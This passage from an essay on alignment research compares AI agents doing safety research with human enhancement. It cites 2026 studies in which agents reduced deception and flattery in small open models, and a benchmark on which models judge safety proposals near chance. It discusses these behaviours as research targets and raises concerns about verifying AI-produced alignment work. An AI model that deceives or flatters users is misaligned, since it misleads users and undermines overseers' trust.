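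So on present evidence, adult methods do not make the proposal workable. It needs either a halt of about forty years or more, or a breakthrough in a field where nobody has yet shown a practical way to achieve large gains.

### AI systems that study alignment

AI companies can set AI systems to work on alignment, which is quicker than enhancing people. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be capable enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer.

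Results from 2026 give some support to both sides. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Anthropic ten measurable problems in small open models, such as deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This work is valuable and would otherwise have taken scarce human time. But the agents could measure whether each method worked, and the models were much weaker than the ones that cause most concern.

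Judging an idea before anyone can test it is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing on all 92 pairs would do at least as well as that model about once in 25 attempts. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

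The same models had become far better at mathematics and programming in the meantime, so judgement about safety research evidently does not improve automatically with other abilities. Human enhancement could have the same problem, because an embryo programme would select for IQ, and judgement might not improve with it. Humans do, however, start from a higher level on this test.

Augmented researchers' work would also be hard to check. Wei Dai pointed out to Yudkowsky that if present institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, policymakers cannot tell whether Yudkowsky's warnings are right. They would have the same trouble judging a solution announced by augmented people. They could ask augmented experts from rival countries to check it, since those experts would have strong reasons to find mistakes. Companies can also have different AI systems check one another, but systems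 trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes.

AI systems can now propose and test many ideas in alignment research, and capable people can judge the ones that experiments can't settle. Augmented people could be better judges if the research is still unfinished in the 2060s. Until then, any additional good judgement has to come from people who are already alive.
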